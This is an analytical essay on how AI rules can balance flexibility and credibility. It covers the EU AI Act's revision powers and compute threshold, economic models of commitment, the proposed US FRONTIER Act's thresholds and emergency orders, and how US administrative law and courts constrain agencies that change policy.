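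Kolt and colleagues argue for early action because harm can grow much faster than the cost of preventing it. Suppose a faulty trading program runs at one bank and the number of affected banks doubles each week. After ten weeks, the fault has reached 1,024 banks, while the cost of an extra check at the first bank has grown only tenfold. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators tighten a safety standard when interim tests show a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. Regulators who act early will sometimes be wrong, so they also need to be able to withdraw a measure. The argument applies only to harms that spread in this way, and Kolt and colleagues accept that systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

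Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reach a similar view from the history of regulation. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), they recall that early railway authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the idea that lawmakers get only one chance to regulate AI. They think that doing nothing is also a decision with consequences, and that changing a rule after learning more is a normal part of regulating anything that keeps changing.

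The essay calls for regulatory learning, in which officials gather evidence throughout a rule's life and also review how well they are learning from it. This is hard because political agreement is hard to reach, so institutions tend to leave rules alone even when the evidence changes. But the essay's opening example involves political pressure. When the European Commission announced in 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed Europe to go easier on large American companies. A procedure that makes it easier to act on new evidence also makes it easier to give in to pressure, and the essay offers no test for telling the two apart.

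### Flexible in which direction

People who ask for flexible AI rules often want opposite things. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to tighten a standard quickly. So does *The Closing Window*, which expects that governments will have to lower their compute thresholds. Others hope that flexibility will mean fewer binding rules. Winter and Bullock cite Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock themselves take a middle position, wanting few costly duties now and more if the danger becomes clear.

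Opponents of regulation don't always want flexibility. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because it would have closed off options. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably not have reversed the ban soon or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

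Whether firms invest depends partly on the direction in which a rule can change. In the earlier example, a firm spent 100 on safeguards that were worth 150 if the rule survived and nothing if the government dropped it. Suppose instead that the government can only make the rule stricter, and that the stricter version would cost the firm another 20. The firm still gains 30, so it builds the safeguards. Companies have more reason to hold back if a new rule would make their existing safeguards useless, or if the government might abandon the rule. A government that wants early investment in safety can therefore keep the power to add to a duty, but it has to be more careful with the power to remove one.

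### What the European Commission may change

The EU's AI Act contains powers of both kinds. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems through delegated acts. A new use must fall within an area the Act already names, such as employment or education, and must be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission can delete a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission can also update the compute threshold for general-purpose models and the criteria for placing individual models in the systemic-risk class.

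The Parliament or the Council can veto each delegated act or revoke these powers, which otherwise renew every five years. So a company knows who can change the lists and will usually have months of warning. The Omnibus also added a power for products under other EU safety law, but that power can only reduce duties.

Much of the Act lies outside these powers. Winter and Bullock point out that the Commission can't choose to regulate companies instead of models, because the legislature fixed that choice in the Act. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new model, with a full set of duties, or a new version of the old one.

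The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations shows that a power to revise rules may achieve little if nobody uses it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the EU's delegated acts as a way to revise thresholds quickly. Article 51, as published by the European Commission, says that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds in light of technological developments. Yet Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models would probably pass it within months. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still contained the same threshold in September 2026, after the Omnibus.

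The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Article 51 mentions better algorithms, which are an argument for lowering the threshold. It also says thresholds should reflect the state of the art, which suggests raising the threshold as the largest models grow. The Commission can still classify an individual model as systemic-risk even if it falls below the threshold. But a developer just above the threshold has to comply while it waits to learn whether the rule was meant for models like its own.

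A code of practice adds a layer that is easier to revise. The Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers broadly, and the voluntary code sets out how to meet them. According to Winter and Bullock, the code requires a developer to write a detailed safety and security framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it. Some of these documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Companies that don't sign the code must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act.

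The Omnibus made the code less formal. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a legal measure that member states help to supervise. The final text published by the Council of the EU removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. Developers can still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate, but they don't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Following the code therefore protects them less than following a standard would if the Commission later disagrees about what the law requires.

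### Who answers for an adaptive rule

An "adaptive" rule can be one that officials change without being accountable to anyone. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, base this objection on the legal sociologist Vilhelm Aubert's view that one of law's main tasks is to let people form secure expectations. The AI Act leaves much to voluntary codes, technical standards and the Commission's own measures. Larsson and colleagues consider this unavoidable in a fast-moving field, but they think it makes the law less predictable and could reduce people's trust in it.

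They treat predictability and flexibility as matters of degree. Sweden's contract law dates from 1915 and still works, although business has changed enormously, because courts can interpret its general terms. This gives some support to open-ended standards, but Swedish courts have had a century of disputes in which to settle what the terms mean, while AI developers have had a few years, and their technology may change again before the first cases reach a higher court.

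Some proposals would move decisions further from elected politicians. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) propose that government and industry set standards together and that a market of auditors check compliance. They expect this to give businesses more clarity, and it might, since auditors could tell a company early whether it meets the standard. But voters would find it harder to know whom to blame for a bad standard.

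Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict. For example, an agency that skips public comment can respond faster, but the public loses its say. They would limit the power the legislature delegates to agencies and keep those agencies answerable to elected politicians. They also argue that a government without prepared institutions is more likely to react to a crisis with sweeping emergency measures, which would be far less democratic than ordinary agency rules.

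That reply is convincing for powers to collect information and test models, because those powers are hard to use against a company. It is less convincing for powers to halt a model or force changes to it. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because they worry that a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Their example is the US government's contract dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appears to them to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. White House oversight would be little help in a case like that.

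Oversight is also better at stopping bad changes than at producing necessary ones. The European Parliament and the Council can veto a new compute threshold, but they cannot use the veto to make the Commission propose one.

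## The case for fixing how rules may change

The European Commission might have revisited its compute threshold under a better procedure, such as one requiring it to review the number every two years and publish its reasons for keeping it. Supporters of the third position, bounded discretion, want lawmakers to fix such procedures in advance, along with limits and notice periods, and leave the content of the rules to officials.

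The main argument for fixing how rules may change is that a procedure goes out of date more slowly than a rule. A compute threshold may stop making sense within three years, but a requirement to give six months' notice of a new threshold makes sense wherever the threshold is set.

In the earlier example, a firm's safeguards cost 100 and are worth 150, but only if the rule survives. Suppose a fixed rule has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, because parliament may repeal it once it looks outdated. The safeguards then have an expected value of 90, and the firm doesn't build them. Suppose instead that officials can adjust the rule within limits, and that even the worst adjustment leaves the safeguards worth 120. If this arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, the expected value is at least 108 and the firm builds them. The limits matter because if officials could push the value down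 to 110, the expected value could be as low as 99 and the firm might not build.

A legislature can rewrite a procedure for changing rules, just as it can repeal a fixed rule. But it has less reason to rewrite the procedure, because officials can use it to correct a bad rule without breaking a promise. A more serious difficulty is that lawmakers have to choose the limits on those changes now, and they may choose badly for the same reasons that they write bad rules.

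### A price for overriding the rule

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) starts from the temptation to inflate that Kydland and Prescott had described. One known remedy was to hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But such a banker does too little when a severe shock hits the economy. Lohmann therefore lets the government override the banker after seeing the shock, with a fixed penalty for doing so.

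Suppose an override carries a penalty of 10 for the government, in political embarrassment and legislative time. If it is tempted to override for a gain of 4, it would end up 6 worse off, so it doesn't. In an emergency where overriding is worth 30, it acts and ends up 20 better off. With no penalty, it would also override for the gain of 4, and with a penalty of 50, it would do nothing in the emergency. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero but low enough that the government would still override in some cases.

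In Lohmann's model, the government never has to use its power to override the central banker. In ordinary times the banker sets policy freely, and in a severe shock the banker adjusts policy just enough that overriding isn't worthwhile for the government. A power that nobody has used for years may therefore still affect what officials do.

A fixed burden on overriding a rule works only if emergencies are worth more to the government than temptations are. Suppose lobbying makes a bad exemption worth 15 to the government, while a real emergency is worth 12. Any burden large enough to stop the exemption also stops the emergency response. A temptation can also grow until the burden no longer deters it. If it is worth 4 today and grows by half each year, it is worth 13.5 after three years, which exceeds a burden of 10. EU lawmakers took on a burden of this kind when they postponed the high-risk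 deadline.

### Freedom up to a limit

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied hard limits instead of a price. In their model, a person decides in advance which saving choices to leave open to their future self. That future self will know how urgently they need money, which nobody else can verify, but will also be tempted to spend too much. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to set a minimum amount of saving and allow any amount above it.

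The same reasoning can apply to an agency that may postpone a deadline. In this simplified, invented example, the best delay for the public is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, and only the agency knows which. Industry pressure makes the agency choose a delay a quarter longer than the best one. The harm of a mistake is the square of the error in months.

| What the legislature allows | Average harm |
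| --- | --- |
| A delay of exactly six months | 12 |
| Any delay the agency chooses | 3 |
| Any delay up to ten months | 1.3 |

Ten months is the best cap here. The agency reaches it whenever the right delay is more than eight months, and in those cases the right delay averages ten. The cap is sometimes too tight, as when a 12-month delay would be right, but it prevents more harm than it causes.

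The result depends on the decision-maker knowing something that the law can't test for. If outsiders could verify the need, the legislature could simply write it into the rule. The temptation must also always run in the same direction. The remaining condition concerns how common different levels of need are. Let θ be the need, *f*(θ) how frequently it occurs, and β a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the temptation is stronger. When *f* is smooth, a cap is the best arrangement if

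θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for every need below the level at which the cap starts to bind. In the example, β is 0.8 and the right-hand side is −6, so a need that is 1 per cent greater can be at most about 6 per cent rarer. All needs there are equally common, so the condition holds easily.

If great needs are much rarer than moderate ones, the legislature may do better by also ruling out some intermediate delays. For instance, it could allow delays of up to four months or of exactly ten. Many agencies with moderate needs would then settle for four months, and only a few would choose ten.

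A procedure should limit the kind of change the agency is tempted to make. A cap on delays restrains an agency that wants to please industry, but it would not stop an agency from rushing its deadlines.

### What the FRONTIER Act fixes and what it leaves open

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to make a federal AI bill both durable and flexible. In their June 2026 Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the framework must survive changes in Congress and administrations. In his office's July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI while giving developers "clear rules of the road".

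They developed their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), from a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act after seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press statements. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text shows in detail how such a law could work.

It has three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a "frontier model", using more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed private verifier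 to judge whether the framework is good enough.

A framework is good enough if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The requirement is a very open standard in Kaplow's sense. Verifiers propose their own test methods, explain how they will keep up with the technology, and lose their licences if their methods become obsolete. A developer can therefore foresee who will judge it and how often (at least every six months), but not what the verifier will think adequate in three years.

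Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this one of the bill's best features because technical standards that Congress wrote today would soon be outdated.

A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would set the remaining rules. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licensing rules for verifiers, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this authority as narrow. The public can comment on each rule. The Under Secretary must review the framework requirements every year and the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every two years. The Under Secretary must also publish a reasoned decision after each threshold review, which the EU's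 Act doesn't require of the Commission.

The bill guarantees 180 days' notice only for changes to the thresholds, which can be raised but not lowered, so the long notice applies when officials free companies from duties. New framework requirements, which give companies more work, would follow the ordinary federal procedure, in which a rule can usually take effect 30 days after publication. Companies would probably prefer the reverse. The long notice still has some use, because it stops officials from exempting a company the week before a launch.

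### Stopping a model in an emergency

The bill's emergency orders resemble Lohmann's override. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its development and the company's own use of it, if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait for this.

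A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so the decision comes by day 40 at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

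The cost of the override therefore starts low and rises the longer the government keeps a model suspended. That suits an emergency in which officials must act on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a court before stopping anything.

The developer has the least protection in the first weeks. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence at the hearing, but can choose the hearing officer. Until there is a final order, no court can review a provisional one except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, it seems no court would ever decide whether it had been justified. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise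 unlawful.

In return, the bill would bar every federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. That protection would be valuable to developers after the Commerce Department's action against two of Anthropic's models in June. But it would cover only actions that officials take largely because of that risk, so an official who gave another reason, such as foreign policy, could argue that it did not apply.

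| Device | Serves | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three rulemakings in 180 days | Both | Officials write the details, but by a set date and after public comment |
| Yearly review of framework requirements | Flexibility | Officials can update them as models change |
| Verifiers' own test methods | Flexibility | Tests can change without a new rule |
| Thresholds that can only rise | Mostly credibility | Only Congress can extend the law to smaller models or developers |
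| 180 days' notice of threshold changes | Credibility | No company gets a sudden exemption |
| Justification for changing a company's framework | Mostly flexibility | The company can change first and explain later |
| Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Both | The Secretary can act fast but must keep showing that the danger exists |
| Hearing and court review | Credibility | Someone can check the Secretary's reasons |
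| No other federal route | Credibility | Officials can't avoid the procedure by using another power |

### A threshold that can only rise

The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, and the Under Secretary has no power to do that. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then by the first two-year review about 1.1 × 10^25 operations will achieve what took 10^26 when the law passed. A model trained with that much compute would be exempt from the reporting duties, and also from the emergency orders because those apply only to frontier models.

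Supporters can answer that the leading developers would stay covered, since their training runs keep growing. Those outside the law would mostly be followers, which reach last year's capabilities with less compute. That is reassuring only if those capabilities were safe to leave unregulated. A one-way threshold also gives smaller companies a firm assurance that officials won't extend the law to them.

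King supports the bill but calls the one-way threshold a weakness and wants the Under Secretary to be able to move it in either direction. King also wants the bill to cover any model that scores high enough on tests for dangerous capabilities. King correctly adds that Congress could later replace the numbers without disturbing the rest of the law, but the purpose of delegating the threshold was to avoid waiting for Congress.

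The theory of Amador and colleagues suggests that the law may block the wrong kind of change to its threshold. Preventing decreases makes sense if the Under Secretary is mainly tempted to expand the office's reach, but if the main temptation is to please large companies, the law should restrict increases instead. An increase can also hurt companies that have already complied, because a competitor that is no longer covered can cut its spending on safety while they keep paying for theirs. So the one-way threshold protects firms at the public's expense, and firms that have invested in safeguards benefit least.

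A limited power to raise or lower the compute threshold could reassure smaller companies and still let officials respond. For example, the law could allow the Under Secretary to lower the threshold by at most half each year, with 180 days' notice. Companies would then know years ahead the lowest threshold they might face, which after three years would be 1.25 × 10^25. With threefold yearly gains in efficiency, that would still be about 3.4 times too high, compared with 27 times if the threshold had not been lowered.

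### Explaining a change a month later

The bill requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, but it lets them rewrite those frameworks. A company that makes a significant change has 30 days to publish a justification. It could drop a test that was holding up a launch, release the model the same week and justify the change after customers had started using it.

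How much this restrains a company depends on what it loses by giving the explanation. If a vague paragraph satisfies the rule, the company may lose almost nothing, and in Lohmann's model a government that can override without penalty gives in to every temptation. The bill bans knowingly false statements in reports on new models, but the ban doesn't mention justifications for changing a framework. The yearly audit probably wouldn't help much either, because it measures the company against the framework the company has just changed.

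Employees might expose a misleading explanation, but the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critical analysis of the bill, points out that employees could still report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, but nothing would protect their jobs afterwards. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also criticises this omission.

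Other parts of the bill do more to restrain companies. At launch, a developer has to disclose which risk assessments it carried out under its framework, so a missing test might be visible. A very large developer's verifier must also tell the government within seven days if it concludes that the company's precautions are no longer adequate. King values companies' freedom to adapt within their own frameworks, and a waiting period for every change would also delay improvements. But the bill could require an explanation in advance only for changes that weaken a framework. As written, the 30-day rule mainly produces a record of what the company did, so the real restraint has to come from the minimum requirements, which no company can rewrite.

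### An office without a budget

Those requirements depend on an office that doesn't exist yet. The June draft would have given much of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests AI models for the government. It would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and King notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. The July bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no money for the office, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers.

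The office would have 180 days to recruit staff, propose three sets of rules, read the public's comments and publish final versions. European standards bodies had far more time and still missed their deadlines for the AI Act. The bill contains no fallback if the Under Secretary is late. A court could order the office to act but couldn't give it the experts needed to write the rules.

A delay in the rules would affect some duties more than others. Large developers must publish frameworks a year after the law passes, even if the minimum requirements aren't ready, because the bill itself lists the topics a framework has to cover. Verifiers can't start without licensing rules, and very large developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on day 180, the hiring deadline would be about 18 months after the law passed, and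 the first report could take another six months. Each month's delay in the licensing rules could push back the hiring deadline and the first report by a month, with no final date for either.

The July bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets in its summary. This part of the bill has no delayed start date, so states would apparently lose these powers as soon as the law passed. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

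Supporters reply that the office can be small because private verifiers would do most of the technical work. King also thinks Congress should invest heavily in CAISI, which could supply test methods without becoming a regulator. In June, the House science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But money for CAISI wouldn't staff the Under Secretary's office, and private verifiers can't write the rules for their own licences.

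A law that depends on new rules should therefore specify what happens if the rules are late. Congress could let state laws stand until the federal rules take effect. Companies would then know which duties applied in the meantime, and would have a reason to want the office to succeed.

### Where the bill stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Subhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. He also wanted new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

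*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December Trahan had a revised bill that no longer overrides stronger state laws. That change addresses much of the concern about a gap between state and federal rules, but the bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

It also has two competitors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have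 to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

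## Whether agency discretion is unpredictable in practice

Until Congress passes one of these bills, American AI companies depend on how officials use the powers they already have. The case for fixed rules assumes that officials with discretion will change policy in ways companies can't foresee. US administrative law is a good test of this assumption, because presidents of both parties try to undo their predecessors' rules and researchers have counted how often they succeed.

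### What an agency must do to reverse itself

An agency normally has to repeal a rule through the same public procedure it used to make the rule, which includes answering serious objections. A court can strike down the repeal if officials mention an objection but dismiss it without argument.

An agency that changes course also has to deal with the evidence it once relied on. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation decided that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. Its road safety agency dropped the requirement in 1981, under a new president, before it had taken effect. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because officials had not explained why they couldn't simply require airbags, which they had earlier found saved lives at a reasonable cost.

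The history of the airbag rule also shows how much change the procedure allows. The government issued about 60 official notices as it imposed the requirement, amended it, withdrew it, imposed it again and withdrew it again, so a carmaker could have read every notice and still not known what to design.

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a broadcasting regulator's explanation for starting to penalise isolated swear words after years of tolerating them. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) sets out the test that courts now apply. Officials must show that they know they are changing position, that the statute allows the new policy and that they have good reasons for it. They don't have to convince a court that the new policy is better than the old one.

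An agency that changes a policy must also weigh how people have relied on the old one. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the United States as children. Officials had not considered how people relied on the programme. An agency can still decide that other concerns matter more. If an AI developer had built a testing team to meet a federal rule, officials would have to consider that expense before repealing the rule, but they wouldn't have to keep the rule or repay the money.

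An agency's own estimates can also make a rule hard to repeal. Suppose it adopted a rule after predicting $500 million in benefits and $200 million in costs. By those figures, repealing the rule would cause a net loss of $300 million. To justify the repeal, officials need new evidence or must find an error in the old analysis. Davis Noll describes courts rejecting repeals because agencies had ignored the lost benefits or produced new figures that made no sense.

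### How easily agencies make rules

Some legal scholars think these duties have "ossified" rulemaking, so agencies can't issue necessary rules in a reasonable time. If they are right, companies can count on existing rules to last, but agencies will struggle to keep AI rules up to date with the technology.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines the rules that agencies in the US Department of the Interior put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years up to 1975 with the later years, when courts, Congress and the White House had tightened their control over agencies. On average, the department issued over 50 per cent more proposals and over 50 per cent more final rules each year in the later period. It turned nearly 89 per cent of its proposals into final rules in the earlier period and nearly 88 per cent in the later one.

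Individual agencies differed widely from the averages. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by over 170 per cent after Congress gave it new work under the Endangered Species Act. The Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 36 per cent fewer final rules, and the share of its proposals that it completed fell from 89 to 78 per cent.

An earlier study by the same two scholars, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little ossification. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 environmental rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

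The completion rate may be the most useful of these findings for a company. If agencies finish almost nine in ten of the rules they propose, a published proposal is a reliable warning. But Yackee and Yackee could not test whether agencies drop controversial ideas before publishing them. And many of the Interior Department's later rules decided whether to protect particular species, which is very different from imposing costly duties on a few companies rich enough to sue.

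In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the legal scholar Richard Pierce replied to the two scholars. He would judge delay by whether agencies can carry out their missions, and he points to the many specialists who say delay causes serious problems. Both sides could be right if agencies issue routine rules easily but get stuck on a few contested ones, which would probably include AI safety duties.

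### How often courts reject what agencies do

For decades, agencies won about 70 per cent of the legal challenges to their actions, according to the studies that Davis Noll reviews. Davis Noll then tracked lawsuits against executive agencies from early 2017, in areas such as the environment, immigration and health care, and found that the first Trump administration won 23 per cent. The count included cases that a court decided and cases in which the agency withdrew its action after someone sued.

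The largest group of losses came from agencies doing things that no statute allowed. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency claimed "inherent authority" to suspend a final rule, and a court held that it had none. Other agencies lost because they skipped the public comment period or gave inadequate reasons. An analysis in Bloomberg Law found that the win rate differed little by type of legal error, ranging from 24 per cent in cases about public comment to 30 per cent in cases about statutory authority.

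Hostile judges don't explain the result. According to an earlier count in The Hill, the administration won only 36 per cent of its cases with Republican-appointed judges. In three previous studies, agencies won at least 68 per cent of their cases with judges from the president's own party.

The 23 per cent figure covers new restrictions as well as repeals, but leaves out actions that nobody challenged. It also counts withdrawals, whereas most earlier studies counted only court decisions, which may explain part of the gap. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* notes that the rate in environmental cases depends on which lawsuits one counts. Many of the most important rules were still in court shortly before the administration left office, so companies had gone years without knowing which version would survive.

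An invented example shows how the courts could affect a company's decision. Suppose the firm's safeguards cost 100 and are worth 150 if a rule survives. The next administration has a 50 per cent chance of repealing the rule, and there is a 60 per cent chance that someone will challenge the repeal in court.

| Chance that a challenged repeal is upheld | Chance that the rule survives | Expected value of the safeguards |
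| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 per cent | 59 per cent | 89 |
| 23 per cent | 73 per cent | 110 |

The firm builds the safeguards only in the second case. Strict courts can therefore make a rule credible even when the next government would like to repeal it, but only if someone sues. The example also leaves out any losses from waiting for a judgment.

The second Trump administration has faced even more litigation. By January 2026, opponents had filed more than 620 lawsuits against its policies, plus hundreds over individual detentions, according to Democracy Forward's *How Pro-Democracy Litigation Against the Lawlessness of the Trump-Vance Administration is Working* (2026). Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that itself sues the administration, reports that far more court orders have gone against the government than for it. Officials have kept trying despite frequent defeats, so companies can't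 assume that an agency will avoid a step because a court would probably reject it.

### Who decides what a statute means

An agency can also change a policy by reading the same statute differently. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Since an unclear statute can have several reasonable readings, a new administration could switch from one to another. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Brand X* (2005) that agencies could do this if they justified the change.

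Since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law passed, so an agency that keeps changing its interpretation has less influence. If a statute expressly leaves a choice to the agency, courts still respect the agency's decision as long as it stays within the statute's limits.

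The dispute over "net neutrality" shows how this can make policy more stable. The Federal Communications Commission banned internet providers from favouring some traffic in 2015, repealed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2024, each time by switching between two readings of the same statute. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and held that the law did not allow the ban. A later commission can't restore it just by changing its interpretation, so internet providers now have a firmer rule to plan around.

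*Loper Bright* can also make rules less stable. Until a court has ruled on a statute, nobody knows which reading it will adopt, and courts in different regions may disagree. Three days after the decision, in *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court let companies challenge a rule up to six years after it first harmed them. A newly founded company can therefore challenge a rule that its competitors have followed for decades.

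Older cases give a rough idea of how many more rules courts might strike down. Davis Noll cites a study of appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 in which agencies won 77 per cent of cases under *Chevron* and 56 per cent under a less deferential test, similar to the one that remains after *Loper Bright*. The difference may overstate the effect of losing *Chevron*, because judges who already doubted an agency may have been more inclined to use the less deferential test.

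Congress can reduce this uncertainty by writing an AI law in specific terms. If a statute sets a compute threshold and specifies who may change it, a court has little to interpret. But if it only directs an agency to prevent unreasonable risks, companies may wait years for a court to decide how far the agency's power goes.

### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

The US Congress, like the European governments that Gilardi studied, made some regulators hard for politicians to remove. The five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities.

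On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection violated the Constitution, overruling a precedent from 1935. The FTC makes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies in the government's name. The majority regarded all of this as executive power, which belongs to the president, and reasoned that anyone who exercises it must answer to the president.

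The president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. Congress can therefore still use an independent agency to make its promises credible in monetary policy, where economists developed much of the theory of commitment. It probably could not do so with an AI commission that wrote and enforced binding rules.

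This change may make policy easier to predict within one presidency, since a company can look at the president's priorities instead of guessing how five commissioners will vote. But it makes policy harder to predict across presidencies, because a new president no longer has to wait for commissioners' terms to end. The change matters less for the FRONTIER Act, because the Act would give its powers to the Commerce Department, which the president already controls.

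Congress can still regulate how agencies act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules, such as those on public comment. Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to agree, before an agency acts. But a president could leave seats empty, which might leave the agency unable to act. Because regulators have lost most of their independence, companies have to rely mainly on procedure and the courts.

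### A rule that lasted four months

AI policy has already had one quick reversal. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It capped exports of advanced chips by country and extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who has them run a copy. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

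Any company that had prepared early lost money, like the biometrics firm that got ready for the EU's August 2026 deadline. Still, the reversal was foreseeable, because a rule that one party issues in its last week in power is an obvious target for the other. Both governments also acted in public, so companies could read the rule and the reasons for dropping it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

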